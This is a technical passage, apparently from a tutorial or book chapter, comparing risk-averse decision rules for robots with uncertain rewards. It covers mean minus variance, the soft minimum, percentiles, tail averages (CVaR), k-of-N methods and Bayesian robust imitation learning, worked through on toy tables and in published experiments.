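Mean minus variance can also give an option a score below its worst possible value. At λ = 0.3 the Shortcut scores 4 − 43.2 = −39.2, although its value is never below −20. The rule would therefore choose a certain loss of 30 over the Shortcut. Hahami and colleagues illustrate the same failure with ten reward models, eight of which give a response a high reward and two a low one. As the penalty grows, mean minus variance falls below the lowest of the ten rewards, which no weighted average of them could do.

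Both failures make sense if we rewrite the rule as an adversary's problem, as Wang and colleagues do. The price is now quadratic:

score = min over q of [Σᵢ qᵢ Vᵢ + (1/(4λ)) Σᵢ pᵢ (qᵢ/pᵢ − 1)²]

The qᵢ must still add up to 1, but they can be negative. To get the Shortcut down to −39.2, the adversary gives H1 a "probability" of −208% and the two bad hypotheses a combined 308%. The negative weight on H1 means any extra reward under H1 lowers the action's score.

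The obvious repair is to forbid negative weights. The Shortcut then scores −16.7, which is at least possible. *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (2025) describes this version as setting aside part of the payoff so that the remainder scores as high as possible. At λ = 0.3, an even chance of 0 or 10 counts as an even chance of 0 or 3.3 and scores 0.83. An even chance of 0 or 1,000 also scores 0.83. Wang and colleagues object to this indifference and fix it by requiring the adversary to leave some positive weight on every outcome.

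Penalising the standard deviation instead of the variance doesn't solve the problem, as *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* (2023) points out. In Bajgar and colleagues' toy grid, the planner used the mean minus two standard deviations. That rule scores a gamble with nothing to lose below a guaranteed reward of 0 whenever the chance of winning is under 80%, however large the prize.

The soft minimum avoids these failures. Hansen and Sargent note that it ranks actions in the same order as the average of −exp(−V/τ). This function increases with V, so raising the reward under any possible hypothesis raises the score. The score also stays between the lowest value and the mean. At τ = 1.67, which corresponds to λ = 0.3, the even chance of 0 or 10 scores 1.15.

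Mean minus variance also penalises rewards above the mean as much as those equally far below it. If one action has a 10% chance of −9 and otherwise earns 1, and another has a 10% chance of +9 and otherwise loses 1, both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 9, so both score −1.5 at λ = 1/6. The soft minimum at the matching τ of 3 gives −2.9 to the action with the rare large loss and −0.7 to the one with the rare large gain. Markowitz recognised this limit, writing that the third moment might matter to people with a taste for gambling, and thought his rule more plausible for investment than for speculation.

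In practice a robot has only a finite sample from the posterior. When τ is small, a single very low draw can dominate the soft minimum, and on average the estimate is too high. Hahami and colleagues recommend mean minus variance as the default for small samples, because the higher terms of the series are hard to estimate. The variance is also hard to estimate, and by their figures its typical error with five samples is 71% of its true value. Like the 2017 planner, both rules ignore any danger that doesn't appear in the sample.

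### The units of reward

Multiplying every reward in the table by 10 doesn't change the designer's preferences, and the mean and the worst case still lead to the same actions as before. The soft minimum may lead to a different action. At τ = 1 the robot chose the Road, which scored 1.24, but with the larger rewards the Road scores −7.7 and the robot stays put. Multiplying the rewards by 10 has the same effect on the choice as dividing τ by 10. Mean minus variance has the same problem, because the variance grows by a factor of 100 while the mean grows by a factor of only 10.

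In inverse reward design, the value of τ, like that of the designer's reliability β, therefore means little until the scale of the rewards is fixed.

One solution is to give the adversary a limit instead of a price. It may choose any probabilities whose KL divergence from the posterior is at most ε, and the score is the lowest expected reward it can reach. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) includes a short derivation of a formula for this score, which in terms of τ is

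score = max over τ of [soft minimum at τ − τε]

Each action now gets its own τ, which scales with the units of reward. On the three-action table, the rule picks the Road for ε between about 0.0011 and 1.36, whatever the units. Hansen and Sargent point out that the rule satisfies the axioms of Gilboa and Schmeidler, because it takes the minimum over a fixed set of beliefs. Hansen and colleagues show how the two versions correspond, with a matching penalty weight for each limit.

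The soft minimum with a fixed τ breaks certainty independence. At τ = 0.4 it ranks Stay above the Road, which scores −0.08. A coin toss between Stay and the Road has half the Road's expected reward under each hypothesis, but it scores 0.41, higher than either action alone. A robot using the worst-case rule would reject both the Road and the toss. Accepting the toss isn't obviously unreasonable, since its expected loss under H3 is half the Road's.

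Like the worst-case rule, the soft minimum and mean minus variance depend on the reference point. If we measured every action against the Road instead of Stay, the Road would score 0 and Stay would have a mean of −3.5. Under either rule, an action's score can't be above its mean, so no value of τ or λ would make the robot stay.

### Adding up logarithms

Another cautious rule adds up the logarithms of the rewards, weighted by probability: Σᵢ pᵢ log Vᵢ. The logarithm rises more and more slowly, so a gain under one hypothesis doesn't make up for an equal loss under another. If an action earns almost nothing under one hypothesis, its score drops sharply.

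Unlike the soft minimum, this rule allows each hypothesis to have its own units. Doubling all the rewards under one hypothesis adds the same constant to every action's score, so the choice does not change. This is useful if there is no good way to compare the hypotheses' scales.

The drawback is that every reward must be positive, since 0 and negative numbers have no usable logarithm. Somebody has to choose a floor below the worst possible reward and measure every reward from it, and the choice affects the result. On the three-action table, a floor of −21 turns the Shortcut's rewards into 31, 1 and 1, and the Road wins. With a floor of −1,000, the Shortcut wins. The winner changes at a floor of about −150. The soft minimum switches at a τ of similar size, because when the floor is far away, its distance has roughly the same effect as τ.

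## Percentiles and averages over the worst cases

The soft minimum and mean minus variance each have a setting, τ and λ respectively, that is hard to interpret without knowing the units of reward. The percentile rule and the tail average instead use q, a fraction of the probability, which has no units.

percentile score = the highest value that the action reaches with probability at least 1 − q

tail average = the average value over the worst fraction q of the probability

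At q = 20%, the Road's worst 20% consists of H3's 10%, worth −1, and another 10% from the other hypotheses, worth 4, so its tail average is 1.5. Its percentile score is 4, because the Road is worth 4 with 90% probability and the rule requires only 80%. In finance, the percentile score is usually called value at risk, and the tail average is called conditional value at risk, or CVaR.

The table compares the two rules. Stay always scores 0.

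| q | Road, percentile | Shortcut, percentile | Choice | Road, tail average | Shortcut, tail average | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1 | −20 | Stay | −1.0 | −20.0 | Stay |
| 11% | 4 | −20 | Road | −0.5 | −20.0 | Stay |
| 15% | 4 | −20 | Road | 0.7 | −20.0 | Road |
| 25% | 4 | 10 | Shortcut | 2.0 | −14.0 | Road |
| 50% | 4 | 10 | Shortcut | 3.0 | −2.0 | Road |
| 95% | 4 | 10 | Shortcut | 3.5 | 3.7 | Shortcut |

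The percentile rule picks the Road only for q from 10% up to 20%, while the tail average picks it for q between 12.5% and about 92%. The percentile rule's limits are the probability of H3 (10%) and the combined probability of H2 and H3 (20%), whatever the size of the losses. At q = 25% the Shortcut scores 10 whether it would lose 20 or 20 million under the bad hypotheses, because outcomes beyond the cut-off do not affect the score.

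A designer is unlikely to know those probabilities well enough to place q between them. Suppose H2 and H3 had a probability of 3% each. The percentile rule would then pick the Road only for q between 3% and 6%, so a designer who chose 10% would send the robot across the Shortcut. The tail average at 10% would still pick the Road, with a score of 2.5 against the Shortcut's −8.

The tail average can also be described as the expected reward after an adversary shifts probability toward the worst hypotheses, multiplying the probability of any hypothesis by at most 1/q. At q = 20%, the adversary can raise H3 from 10% to 50%, which gives the Road a tail average of 1.5. It could raise a one-in-a-million hypothesis only to five in a million.

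### Coherence

Philippe Artzner and colleagues introduced the idea of a coherent risk measure in 1999. For a rule that scores actions, coherence amounts to four conditions:

- An action that is at least as good under every hypothesis gets at least as high a score.
- Adding a sure amount to an action's value adds the same amount to its score.
- Doubling an action's value under every hypothesis doubles its score.
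- Two actions taken together score at least the sum of their separate scores, so spreading a risk never counts against a plan.

The mean, the worst case and the tail average meet all four conditions. The soft minimum fails the doubling condition, and mean minus variance fails even the first. The percentile rule fails only the last, but this can lead a robot to concentrate its risks.

Suppose lava and mud each have an 8% chance of being worth −20 per cell, independently of each other, and are otherwise worth +1. At q = 10%, a route over two cells of lava has a percentile score of 2, because the 8% chance of danger falls within the worst 10% of cases, which don't affect the score. A route over one cell of each has a 15% chance of including at least one dangerous cell, so it scores −19. The percentile rule therefore ranks the lava route higher, which is the opposite of Markowitz's advice to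 diversify. The average over the worst 10% of cases is −31.6 for the lava route and −20.3 for the mixed one, so ranking by that average favors the mixed route.

The example also shows that the percentile rule can lead to inconsistent decisions. Each cell on its own scores +1, so a robot that judged one cell at a time would cross the lava and then the mud, but it would refuse the same route if it judged both cells together.

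### Planning for a percentile

Delage and Mannor, in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration* (2007), proposed the percentile rule for planning problems whose parameters come from data, experience or a designer's judgement. For a robot with uncertain rewards, the planner looks for the policy with the largest y such that the policy's expected reward is at least y with probability 1 − q. This gives the designer a guarantee that is easy to state, such as "an expected reward of at least 3.2, with 90% confidence".

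Finding that policy can be very hard. In *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (2010), Delage and Mannor found that the problem can be solved efficiently under some forms of uncertainty but is "highly intractable" under others. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), they showed that it is NP-hard for general reward distributions, even if the transition probabilities are known. No known algorithm solves every NP-hard problem of this kind in a time that stays manageable as the problem grows.

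Suppose there are 100 equally likely reward hypotheses and q = 10%. The planner may disregard any ten of them and must do as well as possible under the worst of the other 90. Once we have chosen the ten, the rest is an ordinary worst-case problem. The difficulty is in choosing them, because there are about 17 trillion ways to do so. A good algorithm can skip most of these choices in many cases, but not in all.

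Delage and Mannor also found an important exception. If the rewards have a Gaussian distribution, a policy's percentile is its mean minus a multiple of its standard deviation:

percentile score = w̄ · μ(π) − z √(μ(π)ᵀ Σ μ(π))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the reward weights, which describes how uncertain each weight is and how the weights vary together. The multiple z is 1.28 at q = 10%, 1.64 at 5% and 2.33 at 1%. For q below 50%, maximising this score is a second-order cone program, which standard software solves efficiently. Bajgar and colleagues' planner subtracted two standard deviations, which would correspond to roughly the 2nd percentile if its values were Gaussian.

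For Gaussian values, the tail average has the same form as the percentile but subtracts a larger multiple of the standard deviation, 1.75 at q = 10% and 2.06 at 5%. A tail average at 10% therefore leads to the same choices as a percentile at about 4%. The dispute between the two rules matters only for other distributions, such as those with a small chance of disaster.

Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023) warn in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* that the Gaussian formula can be far off in those cases. If we apply it to the three-action table, the robot takes the Road for q between about 1% and 48%, a much wider range than with the true percentiles. At q = 25%, the formula gives the Shortcut a value of −4.1, but the Shortcut's actual 25th percentile is 10. This error happens to make the formula safer, because the standard deviation still reflects the losses beyond the cut-off.

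### The tail average as a linear program

The tail average avoids the search over which hypotheses to disregard. Another way to write it is

tail average = max over σ of [σ − (1/q) Σᵢ pᵢ max(0, σ − Vᵢ)]

The number σ is a trial cut-off. The formula subtracts from σ 1/q times the average amount by which the action falls short of it. For the Road at q = 20%, the best cut-off is 4. The only shortfall is 5, under H3, which has probability 0.1, so the score is 4 − 5 × 0.1 × 5 = 1.5, as before.

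A planner can choose σ and the policy at the same time. It represents the policy by how often the robot visits each state and takes each action there. The robot can leave a state only as often as it arrives, which gives a linear equation for each state. The value Vᵢ under each hypothesis is a weighted sum of these frequencies. An extra variable for each hypothesis represents the shortfall and must be at least 0 and at least σ − Vᵢ. Since the objective and all the constraints are linear, ordinary linear programming finds the best policy.

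The percentile rule does have one practical advantage, which is that a percentile is often easier to estimate from a limited sample than a tail average. A few extreme draws can move the tail average a long way but barely change the percentile. Ruan and colleagues tested this with two actions whose rewards came from a fat-tailed distribution, with one action better than the other by a fixed amount. The decision maker saw 1,000 draws for each action. Choosing by the percentile at q = 10% identified the better action more often than choosing by the tail average, even though the difference between the actions was larger in the tail-average test. The advantage became large as the tails got fatter.

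A robot with a few hundred posterior samples faces the same problem. At q = 5%, 200 samples leave only ten for the tail average. But the percentile's stability is of little use if it comes from leaving out the disaster. The test used one smooth distribution, with no separate catastrophe like lava.

Ruan and colleagues also consider the case where the reward distribution itself may be wrong. They model this with an adversary that can replace the distribution with any other within a certain distance of it. They prove that, for a Gaussian or similarly shaped starting distribution, maximising the percentile under this adversary is equivalent to maximising a stricter percentile of the original distribution. Their full method maximises a weighted average of the mean and the percentile, both under this adversary. In their experiments it outperformed several alternatives, including a planner that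 mixes the mean with the tail average. However, they scored the methods by the mean and the percentile, the quantities their own method maximises.

### Mixing the mean with the tail average

That competing planner comes from *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020), by Daniel Brown, Scott Niekum and Marek Petrik. They wanted a compromise between averaging and the worst-case rule. A car that cared only about improbable disasters, they point out, might never merge onto a busy motorway. Their planner maximises

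η × mean + (1 − η) × tail average

where η is between 0 and 1. With η at 1 the planner averages, and with η at 0 it uses the tail average alone. The combination is still a linear program, and the planner accepts any distribution over rewards, including one inferred by inverse reward design. Brown and colleagues report that it handles thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

In the three-action table, adding the mean helps when q is too small. At q = 5%, the robot stays where it is under the tail average alone, but chooses the Road under the mixture when η is between about 22% and 97%.

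The planner's absolute form uses the policy's expected reward under each hypothesis. Its relative form first subtracts the demonstrator's expected reward under the same hypothesis, much as the 2017 planner could measure trajectories against training behaviour. If the demonstrator had taken the Road, a planner using the relative tail average would choose the Road for any q below about 92% and would never choose Stay.

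Brown and colleagues tested the absolute form on a factory that must decide when to replace machine parts. A machine passes through four stages of ageing, and at each stage the factory can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very expensive, and this risk grows as the machine ages. They drew 2,000 reward functions from distributions over these costs and used q = 1%, so the tail consisted of the 20 worst.

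The averaging planner never replaced any parts. The pure tail-average planner always replaced them at the last stage and sometimes at the second and third. Between these extremes, the factory could greatly improve its tail average by giving up a little expected reward.

"Sometimes" here means that the policy is random. Randomizing is a real hedge for a factory with many machines, because if half of them get new parts, the total cost lies between the costs of replacing all and replacing none, whichever hypothesis is true. It gives less protection to a robot that tosses a coin once to decide whether to step onto lava, because the planner averages over the coin toss before it applies any caution. A designer worried about a single irreversible step might therefore want to forbid random policies.

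The other test was a grid of red and white cells with unknown costs. One demonstration showed a route to the exit that kept to white cells. It did not show what to do in the top right corner, where the shortest route to the exit crossed red. The researchers drew 2,000 hypotheses from the posterior and set q at 5%.

With η at 0, the relative planner avoided red cells completely, but the absolute planner took a shortcut through one. A smaller example shows why. Suppose the demonstrator's route and the detour each cross four white cells, while the shortcut crosses one white cell and one red cell. Under hypothesis A, the reward is −1 for each white cell and −8 for each red cell. Under hypothesis B, it is −10 for white and −12 for red.

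| | A | B | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour, absolute | −4 | −40 | −40 |
| Shortcut, absolute | −9 | −22 | −22 |
| Detour, relative to demonstrator | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut, relative to demonstrator | −5 | +18 | −5 |

In the absolute form, hypothesis B determines the plan because every route scores poorly under it, and the best response is to keep the route short. In the relative form, B matters less, and the planner guards against A, under which the demonstrator was right to avoid red. A robot that is supposed to avoid unfamiliar terrain needs the relative form here, although the absolute form is just as cautious by its own measure.

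Brown and colleagues also compared two older methods. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which ignores the risk, produced a very random policy that sometimes crossed red and sometimes moved away from the exit. A worst-case method that measured performance relative to the demonstrator always avoided red, but it also aimed to match the demonstrator's feature totals exactly, so it moved erratically and did not always reach the exit quickly. Both forms of the new planner did better across the posterior. The test worlds were small and built to make the differences visible, and the results show little about how often such differences arise elsewhere.

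### Learning a cautious policy by trial and error

A linear program needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities, which rules out most robots. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements. Their method starts with some policy and improves it gradually:

1. Run the current policy several times and record what happens.
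2. Score the same recordings under every reward hypothesis, which gives an estimate of each Vᵢ.
3. Find the best cut-off σ by trying each of these values in turn.
4. Adjust the policy to favour actions that do well, giving extra weight to the hypotheses at or below the cut-off.

The extra weight is (1 − η)/q, on top of the η that every hypothesis receives. The robot needs no more experience than in ordinary reinforcement learning, because extra hypotheses only add scoring.

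In one test, a simulated robot could reach its goal directly through a grey area or go around it. Crossing had a small benefit on average but carried a 5% chance of a penalty of 500. The robot went straight through when η was high and took the longer way round when it was low. Setting η to 0 produced a policy with both a lower mean and a worse tail average than the policy at η = 0.2, because training became unstable when it depended entirely on a few bad hypotheses. Javed and colleagues got similar results with the soft minimum, which changes smoothly.

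In another test, a robot had to collect litter while staying out of a grey border. It learned from three comparisons between pairs of human demonstrations. Being in the white area correlated strongly with the preferred demonstrations, so the robot could wrongly infer that staying there was the goal. The table gives averages over ten training runs of each method.

| Method | Pieces collected | Steps in grey border |
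|---|---|---|
| Mean plus tail average | 8.4 | 0.1 |
| Mean reward from the same posterior | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Single most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Copying the demonstrator's actions | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Imitation averse only to chance outcomes | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The first two rows are the most informative because they use the same posterior and differ only in how they turn it into a plan. The Lavaland test lacked this comparison. Caution also made the robot do more of its task here. The mean reward for being in the white area was about as high as for picking up litter, so the averaging robot had little reason to collect anything. But many individual hypotheses gave the white area a negative weight, and collecting litter was the way to do well under those too.

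In another test, the demonstrations for a robot arm never entered a certain region, which in new environments sometimes lay between the arm and its target. The cautious policy spent 1.7 steps per episode in that region, compared with 13.5 for a policy that used the posterior mean. It also spent slightly longer at the target, 102 steps compared with 94.5, but the results varied so much that this difference may not be real. In the Atari boxing game, the cautious policy landed on average 23.9 more hits than it received, compared with 1.7 for the best alternative.

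Javed and colleagues report the best value of η for the litter and boxing tasks, which favours their method. The gap in the litter task is large enough that this choice probably doesn't explain it, but a designer using the method on a new task would have to pick η without seeing the results.

### The k worst of N

Katherine Chen and Michael Bowling (2012) gave a sampling version of the tail average. Their method draws N reward functions from the posterior, keeps the k under which the policy does worst, and averages the policy's value over those k. The policy's score is the expected value of that average over all possible draws. When k = N, the score is the mean, and when k = 1, it is the rule that averages the worst outcome over many small batches. When k and N are both large, it approaches the tail average at q = k/N.

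| k-of-N | Road | Shortcut | Choice | Choice by tail average at q = k/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-20 | −0.4 | −19.7 | Stay | Stay |
| 1-of-10 | 0.7 | −16.8 | Road | Stay |
| 5-of-10 | 3.0 | −2.0 | Road | Road |
| 10-of-10 | 3.5 | 4.0 | Shortcut | Shortcut |

The 1-of-10 rule is milder than the tail average at 10% because there is a 35% chance that ten draws don't include H3.

Chen and Bowling also explain which rules are hard to compute. Each rule in effect gives a weight to each of a policy's possible values, ranked from worst to best. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* reports their result that an efficient approximation exists if the weights never increase from worst to best and satisfy a smoothness condition. The tail average and the worst case fit this pattern. The percentile rule doesn't, because it gives no weight to the worst values and all its weight to one value further up.

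Mohammedalamen and colleagues combined k-of-N with neural networks in "Learning to Be Cautious", first released in 2021. They train many networks to predict rewards, each with different random starting weights and a different order of training examples. The networks' predictions are similar on familiar inputs and tend to differ on unfamiliar ones. Training the policy then resembles a repeated game, in which each round the algorithm draws N networks, finds the k under which the current policy does worst, and averages their predictions. It then shifts the policy towards the actions that would have earned more under that average. For the digit task, they trained 2,000 networks, enough to draw 20 new ones in each of 100 rounds. They prove that the process converges on the best policy for the k-of-N rule if only the rewards are uncertain.

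### Clothes, letters and obstacles

In the digit task, an eleventh action, called help, always earned 0.25. The 1-of-20 policy chose help for 89% of clothing images and 68% of letters, respectively 46 and 69 times as often as a program that extrapolated from one reward model. The letters for which the policy didn't choose help mostly looked like digits, such as o, s and l. On real digits, the cautious policies chose help less than 2% of the time and were still at least 96.9% accurate.

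Those figures come from training a separate policy for each image. When one policy had to cover all the images, the 1-of-20 rule chose help for only 29% of clothes and about 6% of letters. In that case, the algorithm selects the networks that are worst on average over the whole collection, and these may predict quite a high reward for a particular boot. For a similar reason, the 2017 planner was more cautious when it took the minimum at each step than when it took the minimum over the whole trajectory.

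Mohammedalamen and colleagues explain that every network agrees about the help action on a picture of a boot because training tends to favour small weights. Help earned 0.25 on every digit, so each network can learn to output that number without using the picture. The other ten outputs do depend on the picture, so the networks disagree about them.

This explanation holds only if the networks have enough training data to learn that help is reliable. When the researchers added noise to the rewards and used only 1% of the digits, lowering k/N no longer produced caution. With 10% of the digits, lowering k/N had a stronger effect than with all of them.

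The help action could have been written into the program by hand, so Mohammedalamen and colleagues designed another task with no obvious safe action. There are ten actions, numbered 0 to 9. Action a earns a + 1 if it matches the digit and loses (a + 2)/9 if it doesn't. With ten equally likely digits and no idea which one is shown, every action has the same expected reward:

(1/10)(a + 1) − (9/10)(a + 2)/9 = −0.1

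Action 0 either earns 1 or loses 0.22, while action 9 either earns 10 or loses 1.22. A cautious planner has reason to prefer low-numbered actions because their possible losses are smaller, but an averaging planner does not. On clothing images, the 1-of-20 and 1-of-10 policies chose lower-numbered actions on average. The researchers then added a help action that was useful only when a signal showed that help was available. The cautious policies often chose help when the signal was on. When the signal was off, they never chose help and switched to low-numbered actions.

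In the last task, which involved planning ahead, a car on a two-lane road earned 1 for each space it moved forward, lost 2 for each space off the road, and lost twice its speed for hitting an obstacle. Obstacles appeared only beside the road during training, but also on it during testing. The averaging policies almost always drove at full speed. The more cautious policies drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles, and hit them at lower speeds. Some of the networks had generalised from crashes beside the road to crashes on it, and the k-of-N rule gave those networks more influence.

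None of these tests defined a reward for the new situations. The researchers judged whether the behaviour looked cautious, so they could not measure how much reward was lost by being cautious. A car that drove slowly past harmless cardboard boxes would have looked just as good. The algorithm also stores a separate entry for every state and has to evaluate each policy exactly, which limits it to small worlds.

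### Rewards the robot cannot observe

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, applied the method to a robot that sees its rewards only some of the time. The robot waters plants on a ten-by-ten grid. A monitor shows it the rewards in one half of the room. It never sees the rewards in the other half, though they still count.

With a single network to predict the missing rewards, the robot learned to water ordinary plants on both sides. It also watered cacti, which appeared only on the unmonitored side, because the network wrongly applied to them what it had learned about ordinary plants. Each watering of a cactus lowered the robot's total reward by 1, but the robot did not observe this loss.

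To test caution, the researchers moved some cacti into the monitored half so the robot could learn about them, and put five new kinds of plant in the other half. They trained 500 reward networks and compared the ordinary policy with 5-of-10 and 1-of-10 policies.

| Plant | Waterings per episode, ordinary policy | 5-of-10, relative to ordinary | 1-of-10, relative to ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, monitored side | 3.28 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
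| Ordinary, unmonitored side | 4.13 | 1.17 | 1.16 |
| New kind A | 4.01 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| New kind B | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| New kind C | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

No policy watered the other two new kinds. The cautious policies watered familiar plants more often than the ordinary policy did, even where they couldn't observe the reward, so caution about new plants did not stop the robot from working.

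The evidence about new plants comes mainly from kind A, because the ordinary policy hardly ever watered the others. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suspect that the policy watered kind A so often because that plant's numerical code was the exact opposite of the cactus's, which made it look exceptionally good. The estimate of 4.01 waterings has a wide 95% interval, from 0.81 to 8.02. As with Rob's pot of gold, the robot would have left kind A dry even if the plant had needed water.

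## When some hypothesis forbids every action

The plant-watering robot's reward networks gave similar outputs for familiar plants. A larger and more varied set of hypotheses would probably include one under which watering any plant is a disaster, and the worst-case rule would then leave no acceptable action.

More exactly, the problem arises when, for some large loss L, every action is worth −L or less under at least one hypothesis. Then

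max over actions of [minᵢ Vᵢ] ≤ −L

Adding a hypothesis can lower an action's minimum reward but never raise it, so as the set of hypotheses grows, it becomes more likely that every action is forbidden by at least one of them. A designer who wants protection against dangers that nobody thought of can't avoid this by keeping the set small, because that protection requires a broad set.

Even ordinary hypotheses can forbid every action. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) looks for policies that permit a set of actions in each state and keep the loss within a limit under every model considered. With a limit of 0.5, its method ruled out any such policy in 244 of 384 synthetic problems that involved uncertainty. It did so in 30% of the problems with fewer than eight states and 84% of the rest.

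### Two kinds of prohibition

Suppose H3 gives −1,000 to Stay, the Road and the Shortcut. The worst-case rule then scores all three at −1,000, so it does not rank the Shortcut below the other two, even though the Shortcut is also disastrous under H2. The soft minimum at τ = 10 gives all three practically identical scores.

The three actions are equally bad under H3, so H3 gives no reason to choose one over another. Subtracting H3's value for Stay from every entry in its column makes them all zero. The worst-case rule then scores Stay and the Road at 0 and the Shortcut at −20, and the Road wins the tie if the planner gives any weight to the mean. An averaging planner doesn't need this correction, because H3 shifts every action's average by the same amount.

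The harder case is a hypothesis that spares only Stay.

| Action | H1 (80%) | H2 (10%) | H3 (10%) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Road | 4 | 4 | −1,000 | −96.4 |
| Shortcut | 10 | −20 | −1,000 | −94 |

Subtracting Stay's value changes nothing, because that value is already 0. Averaging also picks Stay, and would rank the Road above Stay only if H3's probability were below about 0.4%. The worst-case rule, the soft minimum, mean minus variance and the tail average never score an action above its mean, so all four pick Stay at every setting.

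If we measure every action against the Road instead, the worst-case rule picks the Road, as it did in the original table. It does so even though Stay now scores 1,000 more than the Road under H3, and it would do so even if H3 were 99% likely. Using familiar behaviour as the reference point assumes that familiar behaviour is acceptable. That is reasonable if people have long driven the Road and know what happens there, but it doesn't help if the Road is closed.

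Javed and colleagues note that a robot that uses a demonstrator as its reference point can outperform her where the posterior gives high confidence that a state is good or bad, and imitate her only where the uncertainty is high.

### A proof that doing nothing is best

Economists have found the same paralysis in a problem that looks quite ordinary. Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2026), in *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics*, consider a policymaker who adjusts an instrument, such as an interest rate, to bring several outcomes to their targets. The policymaker has only noisy estimates of the instrument's effects. Suppose two outcomes should each rise by 1, and setting the instrument to a raises them by aθ₁ and aθ₂. The loss is

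(1 − aθ₁)² + (1 − aθ₂)²

Doing nothing always gives a loss of 2. If θ₂ = −θ₁, the instrument moves the outcomes in opposite directions and the loss becomes 2 + 2a²θ₁², so any action with an effect is worse than doing nothing. Noisy estimates can't completely rule out this hypothesis, which forbids everything except inaction, so a rule that responds to the estimates has a worst-case expected loss above 2.

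Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, doing nothing is the only rule with the best worst-case performance whenever there is more than one outcome. With a single outcome, the targets don't conflict, and a cautious rule can do as well as inaction in the worst case and better in other cases. With at least two outcomes and two instruments, doing nothing is also the only rule that minimises the worst shortfall from the best possible action.

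They still recommend acting. Their preferred rule averages the loss over a very broad prior belief about the effects, updated by the estimates. If the two estimates X₁ and X₂ each have variance σ², it sets

a = (X₁ + X₂) / (X₁² + X₂² + 2σ²)

Without the 2σ², the formula would treat the estimates as exact and could produce an enormous action when both were close to 0. The Montiel Olea rule ends the paralysis by accepting a slightly worse worst case. In this example, its expected loss is at most 8.7% above that of doing nothing, and far below it over much of the range. For one instrument and any larger number of outcomes, the calculated excess is at most 10.4%.

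Rob is in a worse position than the policymaker, who can move the interest rate a little, because Rob must either take the Road or not. A large harmful effect would also show up in the policymaker's estimates, and the rule would then call for less action, but training behaviour on a map without lava gives no information about lava's weight. It is also hard to exclude the troublesome hypotheses in advance. Montiel Olea and colleagues find that the policymaker would need quite detailed prior knowledge of the effects to overturn the case for inaction that way.

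### Limits on the size of rewards

Some hypotheses forbid every action only because nothing limits the size of the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, study the reward functions that could explain an expert's behaviour. If the behaviour is optimal for one reward function, it is still optimal when every reward is a million times larger, but the shortfall of any suboptimal policy is also a million times larger. Without a limit on the rewards, the worst-case shortfall is infinite for every policy, so the worst-case rule can't rank them.

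The usual remedy is to restrict rewards to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1. Lazzati and Metelli object that nobody knows what bias this range introduces. Even drawing rewards uniformly from it isn't neutral. Their example has two states with two actions in each, which gives four deterministic policies, but one of them is optimal for only about a sixth of the rewards rather than the quarter that equal treatment would give. Their method plans with the average of a bounded set of rewards, chosen so that no expert policy is favoured in advance.

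A cap on losses also weakens warnings that deserve attention. If we cap every loss in the last table at 20, the Road's average over the worst 20% of cases rises from −498 to −8, which is still below Stay's 0. That rule picks the Road only if the cap is below 4, which also reduces the Shortcut's loss of 20 under H2 to less than 4. Keeping the cap at 20 and raising q doesn't make the rule pick the Road either, because the tail average switches from Stay straight to the Shortcut at q = 60%.

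### A spurious prohibition and a true warning

The percentile rule picks the Road without any cap. At q = 15%, the Road scores 4 whether its reward under H3 is −1 or −1,000. Averaging over the worst 20% instead favors Stay once the loss under H3 exceeds 4. On this evidence, the percentile rule seems to solve the problem of paralysis.

Now add a fourth action, the Gamble, worth 10 under H1 and H2 and −1,000 under H3.

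| Action | H1 (80%) | H2 (10%) | H3 (10%) | 15th percentile | Average of worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Road | 4 | 4 | −1,000 | 4 | −498 |
| Shortcut | 10 | −20 | −1,000 | −20 | −510 |
| Gamble | 10 | 10 | −1,000 | 10 | −495 |

The percentile rule takes the Gamble. Whether that is a mistake depends on where H3 came from. H3 may be spurious, because the designer allowed enormous weights on features that never varied in training and one of those weights happens to penalise all movement. In that case, the robot has no good reason to stay put. But H3 may instead be the only hypothesis that accounts for a minefield around the robot, and then staying put is the only sensible choice.

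As with lava and gold, the values and probabilities are the same in both stories, so a rule that uses nothing else must make the same choice in both. Changing q only changes which story the rule gets wrong. Under the percentile rule, the agent stays put in both stories when q is below 10% and moves in both when q is 15%. Distinguishing the stories requires more information, such as an answer from the designer or evidence that people already walk there safely.

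### Discarding hypotheses once

The percentile rule leaves out the worst cases separately for each action, so it can ignore one hypothesis when it scores the Road and a different one when it scores the Shortcut. A planner could instead discard the least probable hypotheses once, before scoring, and apply the worst-case rule to the rest. Here, discarding H3 would also lead to the Gamble. The two approaches give different results when a different hypothesis forbids each action.

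Suppose a building has 100 doors and one of them, equally likely to be any of the 100, sets off a disaster that nobody notices until the end of the day. A robot earns a little for each door it opens. If it applies the percentile rule at q = 5% to one door at a time, every door passes, because each has only a 1% chance of being the bad one. The robot opens all 100 and causes the disaster. If it instead starts by discarding five of the 100 hypotheses about which door is bad, it opens only the five doors those hypotheses ruled out, and the chance of disaster is 5%. It would also stop at five doors if it applied the percentile rule to the whole day's plan. Either way, it leaves 95 doors shut, at least 94 of them harmless.

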